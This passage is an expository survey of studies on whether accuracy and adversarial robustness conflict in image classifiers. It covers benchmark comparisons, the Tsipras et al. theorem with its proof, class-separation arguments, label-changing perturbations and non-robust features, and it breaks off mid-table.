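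The 18 networks belong to seven families: AlexNet, NASNet, and several versions each of VGG, Inception, ResNet, DenseNet and MobileNet. The MobileNets are small networks for phones, and the smallest is the least accurate of the 18, at 41.5%.

### Searching for the smallest change

Most evaluations fix a perturbation budget and count mistakes. Su and colleagues instead estimated how large a change each image needed. They drew 1,000 validation images at random and left out those that the network under test already got wrong. For the ℓ∞ norm, the procedure was:

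1. Pick one of the 999 wrong classes at random as the target.
2. Choose a budget ε and take repeated gradient steps towards the target class, much as PGD does.
3. If the network now gives the target class, try a smaller ε. If not, try a larger one.
4. Repeat until the search settles on the smallest ε that works, then average over the images.

The attack for the ℓ2 norm, by Carlini and Wagner, minimises the squared length of the change plus a penalty for missing the target. Both attacks succeeded on nearly every image.

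Adversarial risk counts any mistake, but the target class here was chosen at random, so the results overstate the distance to the nearest mistake. A small change to an image may be enough to make a classifier confuse one breed of dog with a similar breed, while making it label the dog a truck takes a larger change.

An attack can also miss the smallest change that causes a mistake, so Su and colleagues added CLEVER, a score computed without an attack. CLEVER applies the reasoning behind 1-Lipschitz networks to ordinary ones. It divides the gap between two class scores by an estimate of how fast that gap can shrink near the image. The estimate comes from gradients at random points around the image. These points may not include the steepest one, so the score is not a certified bound.

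### The fitted line

Su and colleagues fitted a line to six of the 18 networks (AlexNet, VGG-16, VGG-19, ResNet-v2-152, Inception-ResNet-v2 and NASNet):

ℓ∞ distance = [2.9 · ln(1 − accuracy) + 6.2] × 10⁻²

The term 1 − accuracy is the standard test error, and ln is the natural logarithm. AlexNet's error is 0.431, whose logarithm is −0.84, so the line gives a distance of 0.038. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, that is nearly 10 levels out of 255. NASNet's error is 0.173, which gives a distance of 0.011, or about 3 levels. Halving the error reduces the distance on the line by 2.9 × ln 2 × 10⁻², or about 0.02, whatever the starting point.

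They fitted lines of the same form to the other two measures. The table gives the values on each line.

| Measure | AlexNet | NASNet | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ distance | 0.038 | 0.011 | 70% |
| ℓ2 distance, divided by number of pixels | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.2 × 10⁻⁵ | about 85% |
| CLEVER score | 8.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 49% |

All three fall, though CLEVER falls much less than the distances the attacks found. The ℓ∞ line cannot continue far, because it reaches zero at an accuracy of 88.2%, where the average correctly classified image would have to lie exactly on the decision boundary.

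### Six networks chosen from a frontier

The six networks lie on what Su and colleagues call the Pareto frontier, which means that for each of them, no other network in the set is both more accurate and harder to attack. Every gain in accuracy along the frontier comes with a loss of distance by definition, because the frontier excludes any network that another beats on both measures.

Suppose four networks have accuracies of 60%, 70%, 75% and 80%, and distances of 0.01, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.03. The more accurate networks generally have larger distances, but only the last two are on the frontier, and a line through them slopes downwards. So the fit to six networks can't show that accuracy and robustness conflict across all 18. It describes the best compromises in the set, which contained no network with both NASNet's accuracy and AlexNet's distance.

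The other networks fit less well with the claim that more accurate networks have smaller distances to a mistake. MobileNet-0.50-160 has an accuracy of 59.1%, close to AlexNet's, so the line would give it a distance of 0.036, but it was one of the easiest networks to attack. Among the ResNets, Inception networks and DenseNets, deeper versions had slightly larger ℓ∞ distances. The 152-layer ResNet is also more accurate than the 50-layer one (77.8% against 75.6%), so both measures improved with depth in that family. Su and colleagues concluded that a network's design mattered more for robustness than its size.

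Leaving out misclassified images could also have distorted the comparison. AlexNet's average covers only the images that AlexNet gets right, perhaps mostly easy ones that lie far from any network's decision boundary. To check this, Su and colleagues repeated the experiment on the 327 images that all 18 networks classify correctly. The slope became steeper, with 4.3 and 8.5 in place of 2.9 and 6.2, which gives 0.049 for AlexNet and 0.010 for NASNet. The choice of images therefore does not explain the trend along the frontier. (The same formula also appears under a separate experiment with a different choice of target class, so one of the two may be a misprint.)

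Image size is harder to rule out. The networks take images of different sizes, so Su and colleagues divided each ℓ2 distance by the number of pixels. But if every pixel value changes by the same amount, the ℓ2 length of the change grows only with the square root of the number of pixels. Doubling an image's width and height quadruples the pixels and doubles the length, so the corrected distance is halved. The correction therefore makes networks that take larger images look more fragile than they are. It does not affect the ℓ∞ results, but a larger image still gives the opponent more values to change.

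### Average distance and adversarial risk

Adversarial risk depends on how many images lie within the budget of a mistake, so the average distance to a mistake doesn't determine it. Suppose half of network A's images are 1 level from a mistake and the other half are 19 levels away, while all of network B's images are 6 levels away. Network A has the larger average distance, 10 levels against 6, but at the usual ImageNet budget of 4 levels, its adversarial risk is 50% and B's is 0%. At 8 levels, A's risk is still 50%, while B's is 100%.

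The averages also omit misclassified images, whose distance is zero. The average over all images is therefore the average over correctly classified ones multiplied by accuracy. On the fitted line, this gives 0.57 × 0.038 = 0.021 for AlexNet and 0.83 × 0.011 = 0.009 for NASNet. Including the misclassified images thus reduces AlexNet's advantage from a factor of 3.4 to 2.3.

This second average equals the area under the curve of robust accuracy against budget. NASNet's curve is higher at a budget of zero, at 83% against AlexNet's 57%, but AlexNet's curve has more area under it, so the two curves must cross. Against an opponent who wants a particular wrong class, NASNet is the better network at very small budgets, and AlexNet is better at some larger ones. The averages do not show at what budget the curves cross.

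In *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023) present a benchmark called ARES-Bench. It covers 55 ImageNet models, some with standard training and others pretrained on more data or adversarially trained. The researchers ran AutoAttack on 1,000 images, searched for the smallest budget at which the attack succeeded on each image, and plotted accuracy as a curve across all budgets.

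The curves of the ordinarily trained networks lay close together. Some of the more accurate ones, such as Swin-B (83.4% accurate) and XCiT-L (83.0%), lost accuracy faster as the budget grew. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that these networks' decision boundaries lie closer to the images. But a network that loses accuracy faster doesn't necessarily have a higher adversarial risk, because it may have started with a higher accuracy. If one network drops from 83% to 1% and another from 72% to 1%, both have an adversarial risk of 99%.

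The comparison at larger budgets is better evidence of a conflict. ViT, a vision transformer that processes an image as a sequence of patches, was the most robust to large changes among the ordinarily trained networks. But its large version was only 75.2% accurate, about 8 points below Swin-B.

### Hundreds of networks

If accuracy itself made networks fragile, the pattern should persist in a larger and more varied sample. In *Adversarial Alignment*, Linsley, Feng and colleagues (2023) tested 283 ImageNet networks, most of them trained without any defence against attack. For each network, they estimated the smallest change to an image that would switch the network's answer to any other class, averaged over 1,000 images, each from a different class.

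Distance to a mistake rose with accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.70 for the ℓ2 norm and 0.72 for ℓ∞ (+1 means two rankings agree completely, and −1 means one reverses the other). The most accurate network reached 89.6%, above the accuracy at which the ℓ∞ line of Su and colleagues reaches zero. Making it err took changes about as large as for some adversarially trained networks that were roughly 22 percentage points less accurate.

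Image size may account for part of the ℓ2 result. Linsley and colleagues prepared images in each network's own format and did not divide the distance by the number of pixels. Their most accurate network takes images 336 pixels wide. If every pixel value changes by the same amount, the ℓ2 length on such an image is 1.5 times the length on one 224 pixels wide, a common size. For the same change per pixel, their measure therefore gives larger distances on larger images, while the measure used by Su and colleagues gives smaller ones. Image size does not inflate ℓ∞ distances in this way, and the ℓ∞ correlation is just as strong.

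The attack is a more serious weakness because it took only three gradient steps at each budget. If newer, more accurate networks mask their gradients more, some of the correlation comes from the attack. Linsley and colleagues found a similar pattern with the slower Carlini–Wagner attack, but only in a very small experiment.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) also found a positive correlation between accuracy and robustness, across 326 ImageNet models. To score each model's robustness, they took the geometric mean of its accuracy under a one-step attack and under PGD, then divided by its accuracy on unaltered images. This score differs from one minus adversarial risk. A model with 40% accuracy under the one-step attack and 1% under PGD has a geometric mean of 6.3%, although its adversarial risk is at least 99%. They checked the measure against AutoAttack and report very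 similar conclusions.

The models in both collections differ in design, training recipe and amount of pretraining data, so the correlations don't show that accuracy causes robustness. The recipe alone made a large difference when Hesse and colleagues compared ordinary versions of 19 network designs with versions trained by a recipe called A1, which combines 600 passes through the data with stronger data augmentation and a different loss. Average accuracy rose only from 79% to 80%, but the average robustness score rose from 0.12 to 0.47. They suggest that A1 moves decision boundaries further from the images. A gain this large without adversarial training could also come partly from masked gradients, since the score depends on two gradient attacks.

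### One recipe, 6,466 designs

*Neural Architecture Design and Robustness* (Jung, Lukasik and Keuper, 2023) separates the effect of a network's design from that of its training. It uses NAS-Bench-201, a collection of small networks built from a repeated block. Each block has six connections, and each connection is assigned one of five operations, such as a convolution, average pooling or no connection. There are 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations, of which 6,466 are distinct networks. All had the same training on CIFAR-10, with no adversarial defence.

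Jung and colleagues attacked every network with four methods at ℓ∞ budgets from 0.1 to 8 levels, and compared the rankings with each other and with the ranking by standard accuracy. Rankings under the same attack agreed fairly well across budgets, but rankings under different attacks agreed less. Results also carried over poorly from one dataset to another. Rankings on different datasets were positively correlated under the one-step attack, but the correlation was close to zero or negative under the stronger gradient attacks.

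They also ran automatic searches for good designs. One method, local search, starts from a network and keeps making small changes that improve a chosen score. The table shows average accuracy in per cent over 100 searches, at a budget of 1 level. The last row gives the best result in each column among the 6,466 networks, so its figures may come from different networks.

| Score used in the search | No attack | One-step attack | PGD | APGD | Square Attack |
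|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard accuracy | 94.7 | 64.0 | 41.2 | 18.7 | 69.6 |
| Accuracy under the one-step attack | 93.9 | 69.1 | 48.3 | 23.2 | 69.5 |
| Best in the whole collection | 94.7 | 69.2 | 58.9 | 54.0 | 73.6 |

Searching for standard accuracy found networks almost as accurate as the best in the collection, but their accuracy under APGD was 35 points below the best. Searching for accuracy under the one-step attack instead lowered standard accuracy by 0.8 points and raised accuracy under APGD by 4.4 points. The table doesn't show how accurate the best network under APGD is on unaltered images, or whether it does equally well under the other attacks, so we don't know how much accuracy elsewhere would be lost by closing the remaining gap.

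Network size does not explain these differences. Among 408 designs with the same number of parameters, accuracy averaged over all attacks and budgets ranged from 21% to 40%. Jung and colleagues also changed single operations in the most accurate design of all. Several of these changes raised its accuracy under attack but lowered its standard accuracy. One replaced a convolution with average pooling, which also made the network smaller.

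### How well accuracy predicts adversarial risk

A recent comparison shows that a prediction based on accuracy can work for most networks and fail for one. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) reports accuracy with and without an attack for four ordinarily trained networks on ImageNet100, a version of ImageNet with 100 classes. The attack budget was 0.25 in the ℓ2 norm, half the usual ℓ2 budget for the much smaller CIFAR-10 images. Boundary error in the table is accuracy without the attack minus accuracy with it.

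| Network | Standard test error | Measured adversarial error | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-161 | 16.7% | 42.5% | 25.8% |
| VGG-16-BN | 17.5% | 58.6% | 41.2% |
| Wide ResNet-50-2 | 19.5% | 48.6% | 29.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 21.0% | 54.1% | 33.1% |

The two error rates rank the networks in the same order except for VGG-16-BN, which has the second-lowest standard test error but the highest adversarial error. Replacing ResNet-50 with VGG-16-BN would lower standard test error by 3.5 percentage points and raise adversarial error by 4.6. In the 2018 experiment, by contrast, two VGG networks were on the frontier, among the most robust for their accuracy. A design's ranking can evidently change with the exact version, the dataset and the way of measuring.

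At very small budgets, standard test error makes up most of the adversarial risk, so the more accurate network is usually safer. As the budget grows, boundary error becomes the larger part. Accuracy predicts boundary error poorly, and networks of nearly equal accuracy can differ in it by tens of points.

At the budgets researchers commonly use on ImageNet, ordinary training leaves so little robust accuracy that there may be almost none to predict. Uesato and colleagues reduced an undefended ResNet-50 to 0% accuracy with changes of at most 2 levels. If more accurate networks also fall to 0%, raising standard accuracy from 76% to 83% adds 7 points of boundary error without improving robust accuracy.

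## A distribution on which high accuracy forces high adversarial risk

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues constructed a distribution on which every highly accurate classifier has a high adversarial risk. Because the distribution is fully specified, the construction can show whether a better classifier is possible, which a comparison of existing networks can't. The researchers wanted to explain a loss of standard accuracy they had seen in practice. Their CIFAR-10 network had a standard accuracy of 92.2% with ordinary training, but with adversarial training it had 89.6% for an ℓ∞ budget of 2 levels, 86.5% for 4 and 79.6% for 8.

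### One stable feature and 10,000 weak ones

In the construction, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input is a list of d + 1 numbers, called features:

- The first feature, x₁, equals y with probability p and −y otherwise.
- The other d features are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1.

With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the first feature alone gives the right label 95% of the time. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 weak features has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 1/√10,000, or 0.01. Its mean is three standard deviations from zero, so its sign is wrong only about 0.1% of the time. A classifier that ignores x₁ and predicts the sign of the average therefore has a standard accuracy of 99.9%.

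Suppose an opponent can change every feature by up to ε = 0.06. Subtracting 0.06y from each weak feature moves its mean from 0.03y to −0.03y. The average then gives the wrong label 99.9% of the time, so the classifier's robust accuracy is 0.1%. A change of 0.06 can't turn an x₁ of +1 into −1, so a classifier that uses only the sign of x₁ is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

The averaging classifier is still the better one at small budgets:

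| Budget ε | Robust accuracy, average of weak features | Robust accuracy, x₁ alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 95% |
| 0.01 | 97.7% | 95% |
| 0.02 | 84.1% | 95% |
| 0.03 | 50% | 95% |
| 0.06 | 0.1% | 95% |

The two curves cross at a budget of about 0.014.

### The theorem and its proof

One might hope that some cleverer combination of the features would do well on both measures. Tsipras and colleagues prove that none does. If the opponent's budget is at least 2η, then

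standard accuracy ≥ 1 − δ implies robust accuracy ≤ δ · p / (1 − p)

With p = 0.95, the factor p/(1 − p) is 19. A classifier with 96% standard accuracy can have at most 76% robust accuracy, and one with 99% can have at most 19%. Above 95%, each extra percentage point of standard accuracy lowers the upper bound on robust accuracy by 19 percentage points.

The proof considers a single attack, which subtracts 2ηy from every weak feature. This gives the weak features exactly the distribution they would have if the label were −y. Say that the weak features "point to" the label whose distribution they follow. Two probabilities describe any classifier. Let u be the probability that it outputs the opposite label when x₁ and the weak features point to the same label, and let v be the probability that it outputs x₁ when they point to different labels.

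1. On ordinary inputs, the weak features always point to the correct label. With probability p, x₁ does too, and the classifier errs with probability u. With probability 1 − p, x₁ is wrong, and the classifier errs if it sides with x₁. Its standard error is therefore p·u + (1 − p)·v.
2. Under the attack, the weak features always point to the wrong label. With probability p, x₁ is right, and the classifier is right only if it sides with x₁. With probability 1 − p, everything points to the wrong label, and the classifier is right only if it contradicts all of it. Its accuracy under attack is therefore p·v + (1 − p)·u.
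3. Multiplying the standard error by p/(1 − p) gives p·v + [p²/(1 − p)]·u. Since p is at least 0.5, p²/(1 − p) is at least 1 − p, so this product is at least as large as the accuracy under attack. The standard error is at most δ, which gives the theorem.

x₁ and the weak features disagree on 5% of ordinary inputs but on 95% of attacked ones. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy can follow x₁ in at most a fifth of the disagreements, because following it more often would cause errors on more than 1% of ordinary inputs. Under attack, it is therefore right on at most a fifth of that 95%, or 19% of inputs.

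The proof holds for any form of classifier, training method and amount of data. The opponent doesn't need to know the classifier, since the same change works against all of them. The most accurate classifier possible weights x₁ and the weak features according to their reliability. Its standard error is about 0.05%, so its robust accuracy is at most about 1%.

The training objective determines which kind of classifier a developer gets. Tsipras and colleagues analyse a support vector machine, a standard type of linear classifier, when the weak features are slightly stronger (η of at least 0.04 in this example). Ordinary training gives it more than 99% standard accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training gives the weak features no weight, because the attack makes each of them, on average, evidence for the wrong label. The resulting classifier's standard and robust accuracy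 are both p.

### Stripes and bell curves

The conflict is greater on the striped line that Zhang and colleagues constructed, where the perfectly accurate classifier has an adversarial risk of 100% and a constant classifier has only 50%. Unlike in the construction with weak features, the label of every input is certain, so the conflict comes entirely from how close together the classes are. If the stripe width w is more than twice the budget ε, only points within ε of an edge are vulnerable, and they make up 2ε/w of the line. At a budget of a tenth of the stripe width, the accurate classifier has an adversarial risk of 20% and is better than the constant one on both measures. The two have equal adversarial risk when the budget is a quarter of the width.

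Conflicts can also be mild. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2022) studies classes whose inputs follow normal distributions with the same spread. When two classes are equally common, one classifier has both the lowest standard error and the lowest adversarial risk, provided the budget is too small to move a class's centre past the midpoint between the two centres. When one class is more common than the other, no classifier achieves both, whatever the training method, computing power or amount of data.

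For example, suppose 80% of inputs come from a class centred at −1 and 20% from a class centred at +1, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the budget is 0.5. The boundary that minimises standard error is at 0.69, and the one that minimises adversarial risk is at 1.39.

| Boundary | Standard error | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | 11.2% | 20.8% |
| 1.39 | 13.7% | 18.6% |

The opponent in effect pushes each class half a unit towards the other, which halves the distance between their centres. The classes then overlap more, so the more common class is the safer guess over a wider range. Moving the boundary lowers adversarial risk by 2.2 points and raises standard error by 2.5 points. Both changes are far smaller than in the construction with weak features.

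*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves a similar loss of standard accuracy for linear transformers, which are simplified versions of the networks used in language models. Outside one special case, adversarial training at any positive budget leaves their standard error above the minimum possible, even with unlimited data.

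### How far the decision boundary moves

For two classes, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, prove limits on how far the boundary has to move. They compare the region where the most accurate classifier answers "positive" with the corresponding region for the classifier with the lowest adversarial risk. The Hausdorff distance between the regions is the furthest that any point of one lies from the other, measured within a bounded part of the space. This distance is at most

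- C·√ε if the most accurate classifier's boundary may have corners, and
- C·ε if that boundary is smooth.

The constant C depends on the distribution, the norm and the number of dimensions, but not on ε. The proof assumes that the most accurate classifier is unique and that one class becomes steadily more probable than the other as distance from the boundary increases.

Corners raise adversarial risk more because they lengthen the boundary, which exposes more inputs to the opponent. Rounding off a corner over a length r shortens the boundary by an amount proportional to r, which lowers adversarial risk by an amount proportional to ε·r. It also puts a small area on the wrong side of the boundary, which adds error proportional to r³. The two effects balance when r is proportional to √ε.

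An earlier bound by Morris and Murray was proportional to ε^(1/(d + 2)). For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values and a budget ε of 8/255, that factor is 0.999, so the bound hardly limits anything. The new factors are 0.18 with corners and 0.03 without, although nobody knows the constant C for images. The results for finite data also need between 10¹⁵ and 10³⁰ examples, up to a constant, even with only ten features and a budget of 0.1.

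Morris and colleagues call this closeness geometric accuracy. It differs from test accuracy because a boundary can move a very short distance and still cross a large share of the inputs. Suppose a classifier uses only the 10,000 weak features from the earlier example and answers "positive" when their average exceeds 0.03 instead of 0. The boundary has moved by 0.03 in the ℓ∞ norm, but half of the positive inputs are now on the wrong side, and standard accuracy has dropped from 99.9% to 75%.

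They also describe the conflict found by Tsipras and colleagues as one among linear classifiers, and suggest that a more flexible classifier can avoid it. That misreads the theorem, which covers every classifier. The two results are still compatible, because the geometric bounds describe a fixed distribution as the budget shrinks towards zero, whereas the theorem applies only to budgets of at least 2η. A feature such as x₁, which takes only two values, also doesn't satisfy the assumptions behind the bounds.

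### Distances between classes of images

Adversarial training also lowers standard accuracy on real images, and the right response depends on the reason. There may be no classifier that does well on both measures, as on the constructed distributions, in which case the loss has to be accepted. Such a classifier may exist but be hard to learn, in which case better training methods are needed. Or the definition of adversarial risk may count some correct answers as mistakes, in which case the test should change.

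Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue against the first explanation. For four image datasets, they measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image of a different class. The table gives the smallest distances, with pixel values from 0 to 1, after they removed a handful of duplicate or very noisy images. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet contains a few broad groups of ImageNet classes.

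| Images | Usual budget | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training | Training distance ÷ budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 7 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 3 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 36 |

Every distance is more than twice the budget. Yang and colleagues prove that if this holds for all possible inputs, not only those in the sample, some classifier has perfect standard and robust accuracy. The classifier measures the distance from an input to the nearest possible member of each class and picks the closest class. If different classes are always at least 2r apart, an input changed by less than r is still less than r from its own class and more than r from the others, so the answer stays correct. If the CIFAR-10 distance of 0.212 held for all possible images,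 this classifier would withstand any change of up to 27 levels, more than three times the usual budget.

They point out that the construction with weak features does not meet this condition, because its normal distributions overlap everywhere. They infer that the conflict isn't intrinsic to image classification. However, they measured distances between samples, and the theorem is about whole distributions. They reply that any pairs of images from different classes that are closer together than this must be rare, since the test sets contain none.

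That reply is weak when inputs have many dimensions. Suppose we drew 50,000 inputs from the distribution with 10,000 weak features and measured the same distances. Two inputs differ by a random amount in every feature, and the largest of 10,000 random differences is almost always big. The closest pair with opposite labels would typically be about 4.4 apart, more than 70 times the budget of 0.06. The classes would look better separated by this test than those of any image set in the table, yet the theorem shows that no classifier has both low test error and low adversarial risk on this distribution.

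The measurements also don't show how close a new image is to its own class. The classifier in the proof relies on the set of all possible cat images. A collection of stored photographs can't replace that set, because a new cat image may be nearer to a stored truck image than to any stored cat image. Large distances between samples are therefore consistent with a good classifier existing but don't prove that one does. Experiments on the features that networks use are a more direct test.

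### A good classifier may be hard to learn

The networks that Yang and colleagues trained are better evidence for the second explanation than the distances are. Under a ten-step PGD attack, their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network correctly classified about 93% of the training images but only 44% of the test images. On unaltered images, its accuracy was 99.8% on the training set and 83.5% on the test set. The network was therefore both accurate and robust on images it had seen, and failed mostly on new ones.

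Dropout is a standard technique that switches off random parts of a network during training so that it depends less on particular details. On SVHN, adding dropout to a network trained with TRADES raised its standard accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and its accuracy under attack from 54.4% to 62.4%. Since both measures improved, the network without dropout was not at a limit where one had to fall for the other to rise. This doesn't show how close to perfect both could get. Ordinary training still gave the best standard accuracy, 96.7%.

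Ordinary training can fail to find a robust classifier even with unlimited data. Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, prove this for inputs that vary in only a few of many dimensions. A linear classifier also has weights for the dimensions in which the inputs never vary. The data doesn't affect these unused weights, so gradient descent leaves them at their random starting values. The trained classifier is as accurate as possible, but an opponent can move inputs in the unused dimensions. With enough unused dimensions, a tiny change in each gives an adversarial risk of at least 95%. Setting the unused weights to zero would remove this weakness, but training to minimize standard error doesn't do so because it wouldn't change that error.

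### Changes that alter the correct label

Adversarial risk is defined using each image's original label, which assumes that no allowed change alters the image's correct class. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested this assumption on 100 MNIST digits in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. For each digit, they looked for the most similar image of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts, and moved the original's pixel values towards it as far as the perturbation budget allowed. They asked 40 people to label a mixture of altered and unaltered digits, and counted a label as changed when at least 70% agreed on a new one.

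At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, a common choice for MNIST, people gave 21% of the altered digits a different label. At 0.4 they did so for 37%, and for 88% of a set that one of the researchers had altered by hand. Yet the closest MNIST training images of different digits are 0.737 apart, so the distance between existing images overstates how much an image must change before people see a different digit.

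The same problem affects CIFAR-10 at its usual budget of 8 levels. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) ran AutoAttack against their best network, which kept 74% accuracy. In a small study, people classified the attacked images with around 90% accuracy. The researchers attribute the remaining 10% to altered images that no longer fit their original labels. A classifier that always agreed with people would be counted as wrong on those images.

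On this estimate, changed labels explain up to 10 points of the network's 26% adversarial risk. People still recognise the images behind the other 16 points, so a faulty definition can't explain those. But 90% probably overstates people's robustness, because the attack was aimed at a network and was only a transfer attack on human vision. An attack that searched directly for human mistakes might find more.

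### Counting only changes that keep the label

Suggala and colleagues propose a definition that leaves out changes to the correct label. It needs a reference classifier g, such as human vision. A change δ within the budget counts against a classifier f only if all of these hold:

- f agrees with g on the original input: f(x) = g(x).
- The change does not alter the reference answer: g(x + δ) = g(x).
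- The change does alter the answer of f: f(x + δ) ≠ g(x).

The new measure is the share of inputs for which such a change exists. It excludes inputs that f already gets wrong, so it corresponds to boundary error rather than to all of adversarial risk.

If g is the most accurate classifier possible, the conflict disappears. It has the lowest possible standard error, and it scores zero on the new measure because any change that alters its answer also alters the reference. On the striped line, a move into the next stripe no longer counts as an attack. In the construction with weak features, the most accurate classifier relies mainly on those features. Shifting them by 0.06 alters its answer on more than 99% of inputs, so the definition excludes nearly all of the changes that made it look fragile.

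This solution depends heavily on the choice of reference. If human judgement were the reference and people judged the inputs by x₁ alone, shifting the weak features would leave the reference label unchanged. The shift would then count as an attack, and the conflict would return. Suggala and colleagues acknowledge that a reference with less than the highest possible accuracy forces a compromise. The more weight a developer puts on robustness, the closer the best classifier comes to the reference and the further it moves from the most accurate one. They think it reasonable to treat people as the most accurate classifier, since people usually supply the labels. But Tsipras and colleagues note that networks already beat people on some benchmarks, possibly by using fragile patterns that people ignore. If so, the new definition doesn't remove the conflict on those benchmarks.

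Suggala and colleagues also prove that the usual definition causes no conflict if a most accurate classifier never changes its answer within ε of an input. In their example, two squares are separated by a gap of 2, and 70% of the labels are positive in one square and 30% in the other. Even the best classifier is wrong 30% of the time, but adversarial training in the ℓ∞ norm doesn't reduce accuracy for ε up to 1, because the boundary can run down the middle of the gap. Uncertain labels alone therefore don't create a conflict. If no most accurate classifier has such a margin, putting enough weight on robustness always lowers standard accuracy. They considered it unknown whether a classifier with this margin exists for MNIST and CIFAR-10 at the usual values of ε.

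The new definition is hard to use in practice because an attack would have to check the reference label of the altered images it tries, and a 20-step attack on 10,000 images produces 200,000 of them. Adversarial training would need such checks in every round. The checks would be unnecessary with a distance measure that always put images of the same class closer together than images of different classes, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing one is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly, since anyone who had it could label a new image by finding the closest labelled example. Suggala and colleagues suggest using a well-trained network as a stand-in for the reference. However, a change that fools both the stand-in and the classifier being tested would not count, so the measured risk would be too low whenever the two share a weakness.

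Neither definition detects a classifier that keeps the same label when the correct label has changed. Tramèr and colleagues tested an MNIST network with a certified accuracy of 87% at a budget of 0.4. On 100 digits they altered automatically within that budget, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but matched the labels people gave the altered images only 63% of the time. On digits altered by hand, it matched people's labels 12% of the time. The certificate is mathematically correct, but it guarantees the original label even for images that people read as a different digit after the change.

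## Testing whether image classifiers rely on fragile features

In the construction with 10,000 weak features, a classifier becomes accurate by relying on patterns that a small change can reverse. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues looked for such patterns in real photographs in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They changed images too slightly for people to notice and gave them labels that matched only the change. Networks trained on these images classified ordinary test images far better than chance.

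They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of zero and a variance of one. For two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

E[ y · f(x) ] > 0

It is robust if it still agrees after the opponent's worst change δ within the budget:

E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

A feature is non-robust if it passes the first test but fails the second. In the earlier construction, the weak features are non-robust and the stable feature is robust.

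### Training on images that look mislabelled

The first experiment on CIFAR-10 went as follows:

1. Train an ordinary network.
2. For each training image, choose a target class, either at random or by taking the next class in the list.
3. Run 100 steps of PGD within an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 to push the network's answer towards the target class.
4. Save the altered image with the target class as its label.
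5. Train a new network on the altered images alone, in the ordinary way, and test it on unaltered test images.

As a control, Ilyas and colleagues repeated the procedure using an adversarially trained network in step 1. In the last column of the table, an answer counts as right if it is the class after the true one.

| Labels in the training set | Network used to alter the images | Accuracy, true labels | Accuracy, next-class labels |
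|---|---|---|---|
| True (unaltered images) | none | 95.3% | |
| Random | Ordinary | 63.3% | |
| Next class | Ordinary | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| Random | Adversarially trained | 25.2% | |
| Next class | Adversarially trained | 5.8% | 65.5% |

Random guessing would score 10%. The next-class set is the harder test because its visible shapes are misleading, since every training image labelled "frog" shows a dog. A network that learned from shapes would label test images of dogs as frogs and get almost nothing right. The new network got 43.7% right and gave the next-class label only 16.2% of the time, so it had learned mostly from the small changes.

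In the control, the new network learned little from the small changes. An adversarially trained network rarely changes its prediction within the perturbation budget, so PGD could insert few fragile patterns. The new network instead learned from the visible shapes and classified most dogs as frogs.

On Restricted ImageNet, which has nine broad groups of classes, training on the random and next-class sets gave test accuracies of 87.9% and 64.4%, compared with 96.6% for training on unaltered images. These figures are harder to judge because dogs make up 118 of the 203 original classes, so always answering "dog" would score 58% on a test set with the same proportions. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and got 62.0% with random labels and 33.4% with next-class labels.

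Ilyas and colleagues give only standard accuracy for these networks. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, also measured robust accuracy when they ran a version of the random-label experiment on five sets of medical images. On PathMNIST, a set of tissue images, networks trained on the relabelled images reached 59.2% accuracy, averaged over the classes, compared with 11% for guessing. Ordinary training on the original images gave 88.6%, and adversarial training gave 76.1%. Under AutoAttack, at an ℓ∞ budget of 4 levels, every network with ordinary training had an accuracy of at most 0.04%, whether it was trained on original or relabelled images. The adversarially trained networks had accuracies between 57% and 74%, depending on the dataset.

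### Rebuilding images from one network's features

The second experiment kept the correct labels and tried to limit which features could predict them. The last layer of a network computes its class scores from a list of numbers, which Ilyas and colleagues treat as the network's features. They rebuilt each training image so that it kept those numbers and little else:

1. Train a network, either ordinarily or adversarially.
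2. Record the network's features for a training image x with label y.
3. Pick another training image at random, whatever its class.
4. Change this second image in 1,000 gradient steps until its features are close to those of x.
5. Save the result with the label y.
6. Train a new network on the rebuilt images in the ordinary way.

The starting image is random so that anything the steps leave unchanged has no connection with the label. Ilyas and colleagues also tried starting from random noise. The table gives accuracy on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set, with ℓ2 budgets for the last two columns.

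| Training set | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, 0.25 | Robust accuracy, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
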